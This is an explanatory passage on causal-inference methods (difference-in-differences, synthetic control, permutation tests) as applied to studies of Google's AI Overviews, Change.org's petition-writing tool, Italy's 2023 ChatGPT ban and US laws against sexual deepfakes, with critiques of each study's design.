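A positive effect on Reddit and a negative one on Wikipedia could both be real, because a summary can replace an encyclopedia article but may only draw attention to a discussion. The estimated gain on Reddit was 2.3 times as large in forums about opinions and experiences as in forums about facts. It faded after Google released AI Mode, a conversational version of search, worldwide in August 2025, and by November it was indistinguishable from zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were getting from AI Mode what they had previously gone to Reddit for. The gain would also have faded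 if it came from a temporary surge of political discussion, although their data show it holding steady from April to July 2025.

The Wikipedia estimate is more credible than the Reddit one. It compares the same articles across languages, which removes differences in subject matter, whereas the Reddit estimate compares general forums with adult ones, where people discuss almost entirely different things.

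### Change.org's eleven weeks

Change.org's writing tool provides a simpler comparison because the petition site records each writer's country. The United States, Britain and Canada had the tool from 2 October 2023, and Australia got it in late December. Change.org employees told Corpus and colleagues that internal logistics caused the delay, so there is little reason to think it depended on how Australian petitions were doing.

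The study covers 279,131 petitions, of which 237,020 come from the 65 weeks before testing began and 42,111 from the eleven weeks when only Australia lacked the tool. All the treated countries got the tool at the same time, and the data end before Australia got it. ATT(g,t) therefore reduces to one effect per week, ATT(t), and there are no forbidden comparisons.

| Outcome | Level before | Estimated effect of access |
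|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words |
| Median reading level | US school grade 8 | +1.5 grades |
| Average similarity between petitions | 0.240 | +0.056 |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points |
| Petitions with at least 10 signatures | 39% | −5.3 points |

Access changed the text a great deal, but it didn't bring petitions more support. Poor writing doesn't seem to be the reason. Raters who didn't know the petitions' communities scored writing quality at 3.4 out of 5 for a sample from after the launch, compared with 2.7 for one from before it. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the AI drafts may lack substance, that readers may distrust them, or that people may do less to promote a petition they didn't write themselves.

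These are the effects of having access to the tool, which not everyone used. In the last of the eleven weeks, a classifier flagged 68% of petitions in the three treated countries as AI-written. It also flagged 28% in Australia, partly by mistake and partly because Australians could use other AI tools.

### Relying on Australia

Australia supplied only 20,243 of the roughly 362,000 petitions in the wider dataset, yet every estimate depends on it. Any change specific to Australia in those eleven weeks would bias the tool's estimated effect in the opposite direction. For example, Australians voted in a constitutional referendum on 14 October 2023, near the end of the second week. If the campaign made people there more willing to sign petitions, the tool would appear to have reduced signatures elsewhere. A placebo test with a false launch in October 2022 found no significant effects, which makes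 a seasonal explanation less likely but can't rule out a one-off event.

The fall in signatures is statistically significant when Corpus and colleagues cluster the standard errors by month, but the company assigned access by country. Clustering by country gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 11.6 points to a rise of 1.0 for signatures, and from a fall of 8.3 to a rise of 3.3 for comments. With only four countries, these intervals may still be too narrow. A permutation test would not help, since its lowest possible p-value with four countries is 0.25. The data are therefore evidence against a large improvement in outcomes, but they don't establish that the tool did harm.

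The evidence for the change in text is much stronger, because Australia later went through the same change. Before the tool arrived, fewer than 1% of petition titles in each country contained "implement". The share jumped to 4–5% in the first three countries in October, and a similar jump followed in Australia around December. An Australian event in October could not have caused both jumps.

Corpus and colleagues also compared each treated country with a synthetic control, a mix of Australia, New Zealand and India weighted to match that country's petitions before it got the tool. New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but their petitions had followed different trends, so they were unsuitable as direct comparisons. The estimates were similar in direction and size to the originals. This makes it less likely that an event specific to Australia explains the results, provided that New Zealand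 and India have substantial weight in the mix. If Australia has nearly all the weight, the check repeats the original comparison.

When the researchers extended the data to 31 December, the estimated effects on text in the last two weeks were no longer significant. Australians had probably begun to use the tool too, so subtracting Australia's change removed the effect from the estimate, even though the tool was still working in the other countries.

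### Estimating effects across the full AI Overviews calendar

The AI Overviews rollout also leaves fewer and fewer countries for comparison, but the number falls more slowly. To estimate the rollout's effects properly, a researcher would need monthly search traffic by the reader's country, which the Wikipedia data don't provide. A researcher who had that breakdown could estimate a group-time effect for each launch cohort in each month, using log traffic as the outcome.

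The available comparisons shrink with each launch. The table takes March 2025 as the date for the EU.

| Months | Newly treated countries | Countries left for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2024 | United States | All others |
| August and September 2024 | Britain, India, Japan, Indonesia, Mexico, Brazil | All others |
| October 2024 to February 2025 | Many more, in stages | EU countries and those that Google left out |
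| March 2025 onwards | EU countries, except France | 14 countries, including France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba |

To estimate the effect in the United States in December 2024, the researcher would take the American change since April and subtract the average change in EU countries over the same period. For Japan in the same month, both changes would start from July. The EU countries can serve as comparisons through February 2025, which allows ten monthly estimates for the United States and seven for the August cohort.

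The comparison group should stay the same throughout. If the American estimates used the whole world in July and only the EU in December, a difference between the two months might come from the change in comparison countries. Using the EU countries in every month avoids this but makes the estimates somewhat less precise.

The American baseline also needs care because, according to Zhang and colleagues, Google had offered an early version to volunteers since May 2023 and began testing it on a small share of other American users in March 2024. Moving the baseline back to February 2024 would avoid the second test.

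Averaging effects by months since launch would be misleading because the product kept changing. The sixth month of exposure was October 2024 in the United States and August 2025 in Germany, and Aral and colleagues found in their audit that summaries had become much more common by August 2025. Averages for each calendar month would be easier to interpret.

The only countries known to have remained without summaries from March 2025 are the 14 where the audit found none. Aral and colleagues name five of them. China blocks both Google and Wikipedia, and readers in Turkey, Iran and Cuba may not show how German readers would have behaved without summaries. That leaves France as the most plausible comparison for the EU cohort, but a study that used only France would depend on it as heavily as the Change.org study depends on Australia.

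France makes a better version of the Wikipedia study possible, with German as the exposed language and French as the comparison. About 90% of the German edition's traffic comes from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and about 77% of the French edition's comes from France. If the three German-speaking countries have AI Overviews and France doesn't, the difference in exposure is at least 90 − 23 = 67 percentage points, even if all the French edition's readers outside France are exposed. The difference in the original study was 40 points. An effect of 13.6% on exposed readers would then appear as a fall of about 9% in the German edition's traffic relative to the French edition's.

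Researchers would have only a short period in which to measure the effect of AI Overviews alone, because AI Mode's worldwide release in August 2025 added a second treatment. Once Google launches AI Overviews in France, there may be no suitable untreated country to compare against in later months, which is also the problem with a model released everywhere at once.

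## Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT

A ban in one country leaves all the others available for comparison, whereas a worldwide rollout gradually reaches every country and leaves none to compare against. In 2023, people in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks while the rest of Europe kept it.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the ban came about. On 20 March, OpenAI paused ChatGPT after finding a flaw that let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Italy's data protection authority concluded that the company had broken privacy law and ordered it to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority issued the order on 30 March and announced it on 31 March, the day OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after adding age checks and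 a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

The timing of the ban is less likely to bias the estimates than the timing in the studies of coding agents. Because the regulator acted over privacy, the date probably had nothing to do with how Italian programmers or companies were doing. The regulator also gave no public warning, so nobody had reason to prepare for the ban.

### A second test when the treatment ends

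If losing ChatGPT reduced output, Italian output should fall relative to other countries when the ban starts and recover when it ends. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, are the only researchers to test both steps on software developers. They used weekly data from GitHub for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks after it:

E[Y_it] = exp(a_i + b_t + β₁ · Italy_i · Ban_t + β₂ · Italy_i · After_t)

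Y_it is developer i's total of new projects, commits and pull requests in week t, and the full model also adjusts for public holidays. Both coefficients measure change relative to the eight weeks before the ban, so β₁ should be negative and β₂ zero. Output fell by an estimated 6.4% during the ban, and the estimated difference of 0.7% afterwards is not statistically significant.

Italy's recovery is evidence against a lasting difference in trends between Italy and the other countries, but not against another event that affected Italy only in April. The midpoint of the ban came six weeks after the midpoint of the baseline period, and the midpoint of the final four weeks came four weeks later. A steady decline relative to the other countries that reached 6.4% by the middle of the ban would have reached about 10% by the middle of the final four weeks.

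Without the separate coefficient for the weeks after the ban, the regression would count those weeks as normal for Italy. Bonabi and colleagues found that novices (the newest quarter of accounts) produced 15.2% less during the ban and were still 8.5% below their earlier level afterwards, although the second figure is significant only at the 10% level. Counting the later weeks as normal would reduce the estimated fall during the ban to about 13%.

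Knowledge sharing, meaning code reviews, issue reports and discussions, didn't fall significantly during the ban, but rose 9.6% above its earlier level after the ban ended. This doesn't fit one of Bonabi and colleagues' main findings, that access to ChatGPT raises knowledge sharing by 9.6%, because Italians also had ChatGPT before the ban. Similarly, the number of new projects didn't fall during the ban and rose 9.9% afterwards. Something else may have increased Italian activity in May, and it could also explain part of the recovery in output.

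### Four sets of results from one event

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the ban twice. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reported that output fell by half for two days. Their larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced that paper and found no overall fall.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Kreitmeir and Raschky, later version | Bonabi and colleagues | Bertomeu and colleagues |
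|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 8,193 GitHub users | 36,358 GitHub users | 88,022 GitHub users | 228 Italian listed companies and 228 matched companies |
| Comparison | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal | Other EU countries and Britain |
| Outcome | Whether a user released software that day | Whether a user produced any output that day | Weekly number of new projects, commits and pull requests | Share-price return |
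| Window | Two working days before and two after | Four working days before and four after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | The four weeks of the ban |
| Estimator | DiD with user constants | TWFE with a separate trend for Italy | Poisson TWFE on matched users | Regression comparing exposed and other companies, in Italy and elsewhere |
| Main result | −50% among users with a listed organisation | No overall change; +1.9 points for less experienced users | −6.4% | −8.7 points for exposed companies |

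These estimates are a poor guide to the effects of losing access to a current coding agent. When the ban began, GPT-4 was two weeks old, and ChatGPT was a chat interface that could not edit a whole project as an agent can.

The 50% figure covers only software releases, which are finished versions that others can download, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. The share of these users who released something on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.4%. About 960 Italian users listed an organisation, so the estimate amounts to roughly 23 fewer occasions over two days on which someone released software. The study's broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and the effect on releases was absent in the next three working days.

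In the later version, less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became more likely to produce something on a given day, by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 23.4%. Project owners also accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty answers had been slowing inexperienced programmers down. Experienced users became less likely to close issues (bug reports and requests), by 0.8 percentage points from an average of 2.0%. Kreitmeir and Raschky treat closing issues as routine work.

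The gain for less experienced users may not be due to the ban, because the four days after it were the last working days before the Easter weekend. Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the analysis for the week before Easter 2022, when there was no ban, and found an increase of 1.6 points for less experienced users. This estimate comes from a smaller sample and isn't statistically significant, but it is nearly as large as the 1.9 points they attribute to the ban.

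Their measure of quality, the share of a user's proposed changes that owners accepted, is also doubtful. It covers every user on every day and counts a day with no accepted changes as zero, so it goes up when people simply submit more. It is almost the same as whether a user had any change accepted that day, and the estimated effect on both is 1.2 points.

The result for all users depends on whether the model includes a separate trend for Italy. Eight days of data are hardly enough to distinguish a trend from a sudden jump. Without the trend, the estimated overall effect on output doubles from 0.6 to 1.2 points and becomes highly significant.

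### Why the GitHub studies disagree

Bonabi and colleagues found a large loss for novices, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found a gain for less experienced users. The length of the period studied can't explain why only one study shows a fall. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that four days are too few to capture software work, which goes through repeated cycles of design, coding and testing. But they estimate a fall of 8.7% in the first week of the ban, which includes all four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied.

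Whether a study counts actions or only records if there were any doesn't explain the disagreement either, because Kreitmeir and Raschky still found a gain for less experienced users when they used counts. The two studies also define inexperience differently, as the newest quarter of accounts in one and roughly the newer half in the other, but Bonabi and colleagues found no gain among developers with intermediate experience.

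The comparison countries are a more plausible explanation. Both studies use France, but one adds Portugal and the other adds Austria and Spain. The regressions also give different weight to very active developers. A Poisson regression estimates the percentage change in average output, so people who make hundreds of commits have a large influence. Kreitmeir and Raschky's yes-or-no outcomes give these people no extra weight, and taking logarithms of the counts greatly reduces their influence. Applying both methods to the same users and countries would show which difference matters.

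The 6.4% fall also depends on the choice of baseline. In early February, Italian output was about 6% higher, relative to the comparison countries, than in the week before the ban. None of the weekly differences before the ban is significant, but together they raise the baseline. With only the last four weeks before the ban as the baseline, the weekly estimates would imply a fall of about 4%.

### What share prices measured

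Bertomeu and colleagues studied investors' expectations, so their result doesn't conflict directly with the others. They compared companies in information and professional services, where AI can do many of the tasks, with companies in less exposed industries. During the ban, exposed companies returned about 4 points less than other companies in Italy, but 4.7 points more than other companies elsewhere in Europe. The 8.7-point estimate is the difference between these two gaps, and over half of it comes from the higher returns of exposed companies outside Italy. The overall Italian stock market showed no significant response.

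Four weeks of lost productivity can't explain a gap of this size. A company valued at 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it lost a month's profit. For the ban to explain the gap, investors would have to expect lasting damage, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban reduced confidence in the long-term prospects of exposed Italian companies. They found no notable reversal in the two months after ChatGPT returned. This is consistent with their explanation, but also with a gap that had nothing to do with ChatGPT, so the end of the ban doesn't help to identify the cause.

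Some of the comparison companies may have been affected too. France, Spain and Germany all announced investigations of ChatGPT in April, and investors there may have begun to expect bans. This would make the estimated effect too small. The main result was similar when the researchers used only British companies for comparison.

### Thousands of users in one treated country

All three GitHub analyses cluster their standard errors by user, although the ban applied to a whole country. Their standard errors therefore do not account for events that affected many Italian developers at once, such as a strike or a university exam period.

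Bonabi and colleagues report a standard error of about 2.1 points, which puts the 6.4% fall three standard errors from zero. If national events typically move each country's output by 3% over a period like this, the difference between Italy and the average of two other countries would vary by a further 3 × √(1 + 1/2) = 3.7 points. The combined standard error would then be √(2.1² + 3.7²) = 4.2 points, and the fall would be only 1.5 standard errors from zero. Collecting data on ten times as many developers would reduce only the 2.1-point error.

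A permutation test makes the limit plain, because with one treated country its lowest possible p-value is one over the number of countries:

| Study | Countries, including Italy | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | 3 | 0.33 |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, later version | 4 | 0.25 |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 3 | 0.33 |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | At most 28 | 0.036 |

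GitHub has users all over Europe, so a study could include the 19 comparison countries needed to reach 0.05.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also tested a false start date, one week before the actual ban. They found a statistically significant fall of 0.7 points in their quality measure, although everyone still had ChatGPT that week. Ordinary differences between countries can evidently produce statistically significant effects in these data. That week was also the baseline for the real estimate, so part of the later rise in accepted changes may be a recovery from an unusually poor week.

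### Getting round the block

Many Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used a version of synthetic control to compare Italy with other EU countries, with data on 25 countries in all. On 3 April, the first working day of the ban, searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher than expected on Google's relative scale. The increase faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the working week.

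Searches show interest rather than use, so the same researchers also looked at Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address. The number of Italians connecting through Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 9%, while the number using ordinary entry points barely changed. Bonabi and colleagues show that VPN searches stayed high during the ban and returned to their earlier level when it ended, as we would expect if people wanted VPNs to reach ChatGPT.

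The studies therefore estimate the ban's effect on everyone in Italy, including people who evaded it and people who had never used ChatGPT. If the ban affected only developers who lost access, dividing that estimate by their share of all developers gives the effect of losing access, as in Raymond and Dillon's study of contract reviews.

Suppose that 40% of Italian developers used ChatGPT and a quarter of them evaded the block. Then 30% of developers lost access, and an average fall of 6.4% across all developers implies a fall of 6.4/0.30 = 21% among those who lost access. None of the studies measured either share, so the 21% is only an illustration. The 6.4% average would be more useful to a regulator considering a similar ban, since people would probably evade that ban too.

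This calculation fails if the ban also affected people who kept their access. In the first version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute the brief fall in releases to the time developers spent getting around the block. Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPN use could only make their estimate too small, but this lost time would make the effect of losing ChatGPT look larger. They also repeated their analysis using only the first week of the ban, because they expected few people to have a VPN by then, but the search data suggest that Italians were looking for one most actively that week.

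Developers could also switch to another AI tool. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard remained available, but Bonabi and colleagues found that neither had launched in Europe by then. GitHub Copilot kept working, so Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and 8.5% in the others. A smaller fall in the supported languages is what we would expect if some developers switched to Copilot, but the difference is too small, given the standard errors, to show that they did.

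## Laws against sexual deepfakes

A law against sexual deepfakes (AI-made sexual images of real people who did not consent to them) may move the sharing to other websites instead of reducing it, just as Italians who lost ChatGPT could switch to another AI tool. Researchers who track only a few sites may not be able to tell which happened.

The main American law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest deepfake sites, shut down between those dates, on 5 May. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*,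 estimate what happened on three other sites.

### Building a comparison from other forums

People all over the world use these sites, so the researchers couldn't compare places with and without the law. Instead, they compared types of content within each site. Website A, whose name they withhold to avoid sending it visitors, has a subforum for deepfakes and others for ordinary sexual material. Website B sorts posts by tag, and the researchers treated three tags as exposed to the law: "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities". On 4chan, an anonymous message board, they studied the "Adult Requests" board, where users ask others to find or make sexual images, and compared it with the site's other adult boards. The data are weekly counts for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025, and 23 of those weeks came after the House vote.

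Ordinary DiD would subtract the average change in the comparison forums, but there is no reason to expect a deepfake forum to follow that average. The researchers instead used a synthetic control that matched the deepfake forum's past, as in the Change.org study. Building one takes three steps.

1. Choose comparison units, called donors, that the treatment doesn't affect.
2. Give each donor a weight w_j. No weight can be negative, and the weights add up to 1. In the simplest version, the weights minimise Σ_t (Y_1t − Σ_j w_j·Y_jt)² over the weeks before treatment, where Y_1t is the treated unit's outcome and Y_jt is donor j's.
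3. Keep the weights fixed and calculate the same mix for the weeks after treatment. This is the estimated counterfactual, and the gap between it and the observed outcome is the estimated effect.

Here is an invented case with two donors and an event between weeks 4 and 5. The best weights are one half each.

| Posts per week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor X | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 18 |
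| Donor Y | 30 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 32 | 34 |
| Synthetic control | 20 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
| Deepfake forum | 20 | 21 | 21 | 24 | 30 | 33 |
| Gap | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

The average gap after the event is 6 posts a week. To judge whether that is unusual, the researchers divide the mean squared gap after the event, (25 + 49)/2 = 37, by the mean squared gap before it, (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5, which gives a ratio of 74. Dividing by the earlier error matters because a mix that fitted poorly before the event will probably fit poorly afterwards too.

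The researchers then run a permutation test, calculating the same ratio for each donor as if it had been the treated forum. If the deepfake forum has the highest of the 27 ratios, p is 1/27, or 0.037. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro left out forums with very little activity and those whose error before the event was more than five times the treated forum's.

### More posts on all three sites

| Site | Weekly outcome | Average gap | Rank of ratio | p-value |
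|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A | Posts in the deepfake subforum | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A | Newly active contributors there | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B | Posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B | Newly active contributors of such posts | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B | Posts tagged "Fakes" | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B | Posts tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
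| 4chan | Posts on the request board | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The increase on Website A is large relative to its deepfake subforum's average of roughly 1,500 posts a week over the whole study. The gap is about a tenth of average activity for Website B's AI tag and a third for 4chan's request board.

The 4chan result doesn't meet the usual 5% standard for significance. Its p-value is 0.100, the lowest the test could give with the ten boards left after the exclusions. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark it as significant because they count any result that reaches its own minimum. The 3,294 extra posts include replies, and threads on the board average about 12 posts. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts and found that 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate. If the extra threads were typical, they contained about 240 extra requests a week.

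On Website B, use of the "AI-generated" tag rose, but there was no unusual change in "Fakes", the tag for images altered to look like someone else, which best matches the law. "AI-generated" can include pictures of people who don't exist. The site had introduced that tag only recently, so some of its growth may come from users learning to apply it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that users may also have stopped tagging posts as "Celebrities" or "Fakes" to attract less attention.

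### Other reasons for the rise

AI image tools improved throughout the period, which would increase posts in AI forums with or without a new law. The donors contain mostly ordinary pornography, so no mix of them can reproduce that growth. The permutation test can't rule out better tools as the cause, since they would also make the AI forums change more than the others. A law that slowed this growth without stopping it could still appear to have increased deepfakes.

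The Act may also have affected the donors, because it covers real images as well as fakes. Website B's donors include tags for voyeur and upskirt pictures. If the Act made people more cautious about posting those, the synthetic control would fall and the gap would widen even if deepfake posts did not increase.

On Website A, the rise began too early for the Act's passage to have caused it. Activity in the site's deepfake subforum was below the synthetic control in November and December, began to rise relative to it in mid-March, and was clearly above it by mid-April, before the House voted. The closure of MrDeepfakes in May can't explain a change in March. Anticipation of the Act might explain it, since the Senate had passed the bill in February, but only if users responded to a coming ban by posting more and kept doing so long after the President signed it.

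Britain's Online Safety Act is another candidate. Websites had until 16 March 2025 to assess the risk that their users would encounter illegal content. If stricter sites began removing deepfakes to prepare, some users may have moved to Website A, which appears to ignore removal requests.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the analysis with 16 March as the starting date. The average gap in posts hardly changed, from 737 to 763, but the ratio of errors jumped from 79 to 635. The ratio jumped because the gap was already opening in the weeks after mid-March, which count as "before" with the April date, making the fit look poor, but as "after" with the March date. The researchers conclude that the main effect is robust, although they can't attribute its onset to a single policy. But a gap that opened in March and persisted would produce much the same average after 28 April, even if the House vote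 had no effect. To isolate the effect of the vote, they would need to show that the gap widened again when the vote took place.

The 4chan estimate has its own timing problem, because an incident took the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April and the House voted three days after the site came back. The request board had been below its synthetic control before the outage and overtook it during the recovery, possibly because people with unanswered requests returned faster than other users.

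The study also treats several events as one. The vote and the closure of MrDeepfakes came a week apart, which is too close to separate with weekly data. Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, also changed its rules in late April. MrDeepfakes said it closed because a service provider had permanently withdrawn, but nobody has confirmed why the provider did so. If it withdrew because of the bill, the closure is part of the bill's effect, and a legislator would want the combined estimate. Otherwise, the estimate mixes the effect of the bill with that of an unrelated event.

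### Displacement and the missing total

Even a perfect estimate for the surviving sites would not show whether the total number of deepfakes rose or fell. If a site with 1,000 posts a week closes and weekly posts on a surviving site rise from 1,500 to 2,000, the total across the two sites still falls from 2,500 to 2,000.

| Posts per week | Before | After, if the other users stop | After, if 700 posts move to private groups |
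|---|---|---|---|
| Site that closes | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Surviving site | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Private groups | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Total | 2,500 | 2,000 | 2,700 |

A researcher who sees only the surviving site estimates an increase of 500 posts a week in both cases. But the closure prevented 500 posts a week in one case, and in the other the total rose by 200. Closing one site spills over onto the others, so their extra posts measure the spillover, not the effect on total posts.

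Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the interventions mainly displaced activity. They have no weekly data from MrDeepfakes, but they cite a total of 48,734 posts over its seven years, or about 130 a week. Website A's gap alone is more than five times that. Posts on the two sites may not be comparable, and MrDeepfakes may have been busier than average by the end. Still, former MrDeepfakes users seem to account for only part of the rise, and deepfake posting seems to have been growing for other reasons.

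Activity on a forum can also fall because its users move elsewhere. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) studied a deepfake community on a different 4chan board from June 2025 until November, when the community moved to another board. Post counts on the original board would have collapsed after the move. Many members knew about the laws and were unconcerned, but the study only covers posts made after the Act was signed, so it can't show whether the Act had deterred other people.

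A study that follows people instead of sites can measure the total. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) did this for laws that require pornography sites to check users' ages. Twenty-five US states have adopted such laws since 2023, and Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking users in nearly all of them. The researchers ran a stacked DiD on browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 internet users, comparing each newly blocked state with states that stayed unblocked for at least another eight weeks.

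One to two months after a block, time on Pornhub had fallen by 54%, but time on all adult sites had fallen by only 8%. For the 25 most popular sites, Brown and colleagues divided every 100 hours of earlier viewing as follows:

- About 50 hours were already on sites that ignored the laws, and stayed there.
- About 30 hours continued on sites that had restricted access, mostly through VPNs.
- About 10 hours moved from those sites to the ones that ignored the laws.
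- About 10 hours stopped.

If Brown and colleagues had only had data from the sites that ignored the laws, they would have seen viewing rise and might have concluded that the laws had backfired. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data come from sites in a similar position. The comparison is limited because Brown and colleagues measure adults' viewing, not the posting of deepfakes, and their data leave out private browsing windows. But it shows that activity can rise on the surviving sites while the total falls.

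### Since the platform duties began

The Act's criminal ban took effect immediately, but platforms had a year, until 19 May 2026, to set up a removal process, according to the National Law Review. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data end almost eight months before that deadline, so their results cover the bill's passage and the first months of the criminal ban, but can't show whether compulsory removal works.

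Most of the evidence since then concerns enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a complaints website on the day the duties began (FTC, 2026). It also warned 12 "nudify" sites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). These warnings are not formal findings that the sites broke the law. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, from the advocacy group NCOSE, reports the first seizures of web domains under the Act. All the major platforms have set up a removal process, but they reveal little about how they decide what to take down, according to Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026).

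No published study appears to have estimated how the platform duties affected the number of deepfakes or how long they stay online. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* calls on companies to include removals under the Act in their transparency reports, which would supply some of the missing data. The reports would still miss deepfakes shared through disappearing messages in private groups, which Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes as a large part of the problem.

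Researchers could get a better estimate by repeating an earlier experiment on X. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes how, before the duties began, a team reported AI-generated nude images to X, some as copyright violations and some under its policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed the images much faster after copyright reports. The Act gave platforms a new reason to act on nudity reports but did not change copyright law. Researchers could therefore estimate the Act's effect on X by taking the change in removal rates for nudity reports and subtracting the change for copyright reports. The subtraction would remove any general change in how quickly X's moderators work.

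### Choosing a date for each state law

The duties under the federal Act took effect nationwide on the same day, but the states adopted their own deepfake laws over seven years. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) identifies California, Texas and Virginia as the first, in 2019. The state laws seem well suited to a staggered DiD, but no published study appears to have used one to estimate their effect on sexual deepfakes. The age-verification study is the nearest equivalent.

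A researcher would first need a rule for dating each law, because governors sign laws months before they take effect and the first prosecution may come much later. Suppose a state has 100 harmful posts a month until its governor signs a law in March. Posts drop to 80 a month immediately and remain at 80 after the law takes effect in September, while a comparison state has 100 a month throughout. The estimated effect is −20 posts a month if the researcher dates the law to March and uses February as the baseline. It is zero if they date the law to September and use August as the baseline, because posts had already fallen by then.

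The first prosecution would be a worse treatment date because states with more deepfakes will probably prosecute someone sooner, so the date would depend on the outcome. The safest baseline is the last month before signing, or an earlier month if the bill attracted wide attention. An event study can show whether the outcome changed at signing and again when the law took effect.

Brown and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the week in which Pornhub blocked each state, since that was when users lost access. Deepfake laws rarely produce such a visible event. Courts may complicate the dates further, because if a judge suspends a law, a dataset of statutes will still show the state as treated. *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (Masnick, 2026) reports that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block Minnesota's 2026 ban on nudification tools.

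Many states also have more than one effective date. WashU Law's *Explicit Images* lists six Texas laws, two in force from September 2023 and four from September 2025. It gives May 2026 as the effective date of the federal Act, which is correct for the platform duties, but the criminal ban took effect a year earlier.

### Separating crimes, lawsuits and platform duties

State laws differ a great deal. A 2023 Texas law punishes people who make and distribute sexual deepfakes. A 2024 California law requires social media companies to take reports and remove the images within 30 days (for both laws, see Willkie, *Congress Passes TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025). Michigan's law punishes creators with up to a year in prison, or more in serious cases, and Wisconsin's protects only minors (404 Media, *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now*). Several states ban the "creation" of such images without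 making clear whether the creator is the user, the app or the company behind the AI model (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026).

A single treated-or-untreated indicator would average over the different provisions in these laws. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) labels criminal penalties, civil penalties and the right to sue separately, which is useful but can't separate the effects of provisions that begin together. California's platform duty and its criminal law on AI-generated intimate images both took effect on 1 January 2025, so only their joint effect can be estimated from the timing. In a regression with one coefficient per provision, each coefficient can absorb part of another provision's effect. It would be cleaner to compare states whose first law contained only criminal penalties with states that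 had no law yet.

Even simple counts depend on how the laws are coded. Ballotpedia counted 33 states with laws covering both children and adults in July 2025, 18 in January 2026 and 36 in July 2026. It is very unlikely that 15 states repealed their laws and 18 then passed new ones within a year, so the middle figure probably reflects a different definition or a mistake.

### Running out of untreated states

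Ballotpedia has also counted the states with any law on sexual deepfakes, most recently in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (Ryan, 2026).

| Date | States with a law on sexual deepfakes | States without one |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 32 | 18 |
| July 2025 | 45 | 5 |
| January 2026 | 46 | 4 |
| July 2026 | 48 | 2 |

(Michigan became the 48th state with a deepfake law in August 2025, but that count includes laws about elections and other subjects.)

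Two states are too few for a credible comparison group, and they aren't really untreated, because the federal ban has applied in every state since May 2025. Any estimate for the period after that would measure the effect of adding a state law to the federal one. Some states were also partly treated before 2019, because they have had laws against computer-generated child abuse images since the 1990s. Ballotpedia doesn't count those laws. By 2020, 46 states had made it a crime to share real intimate images without consent, according to *Deconstructing the Statutory Landscape* (2020), and many later deepfake laws extend those statutes to AI-generated images.

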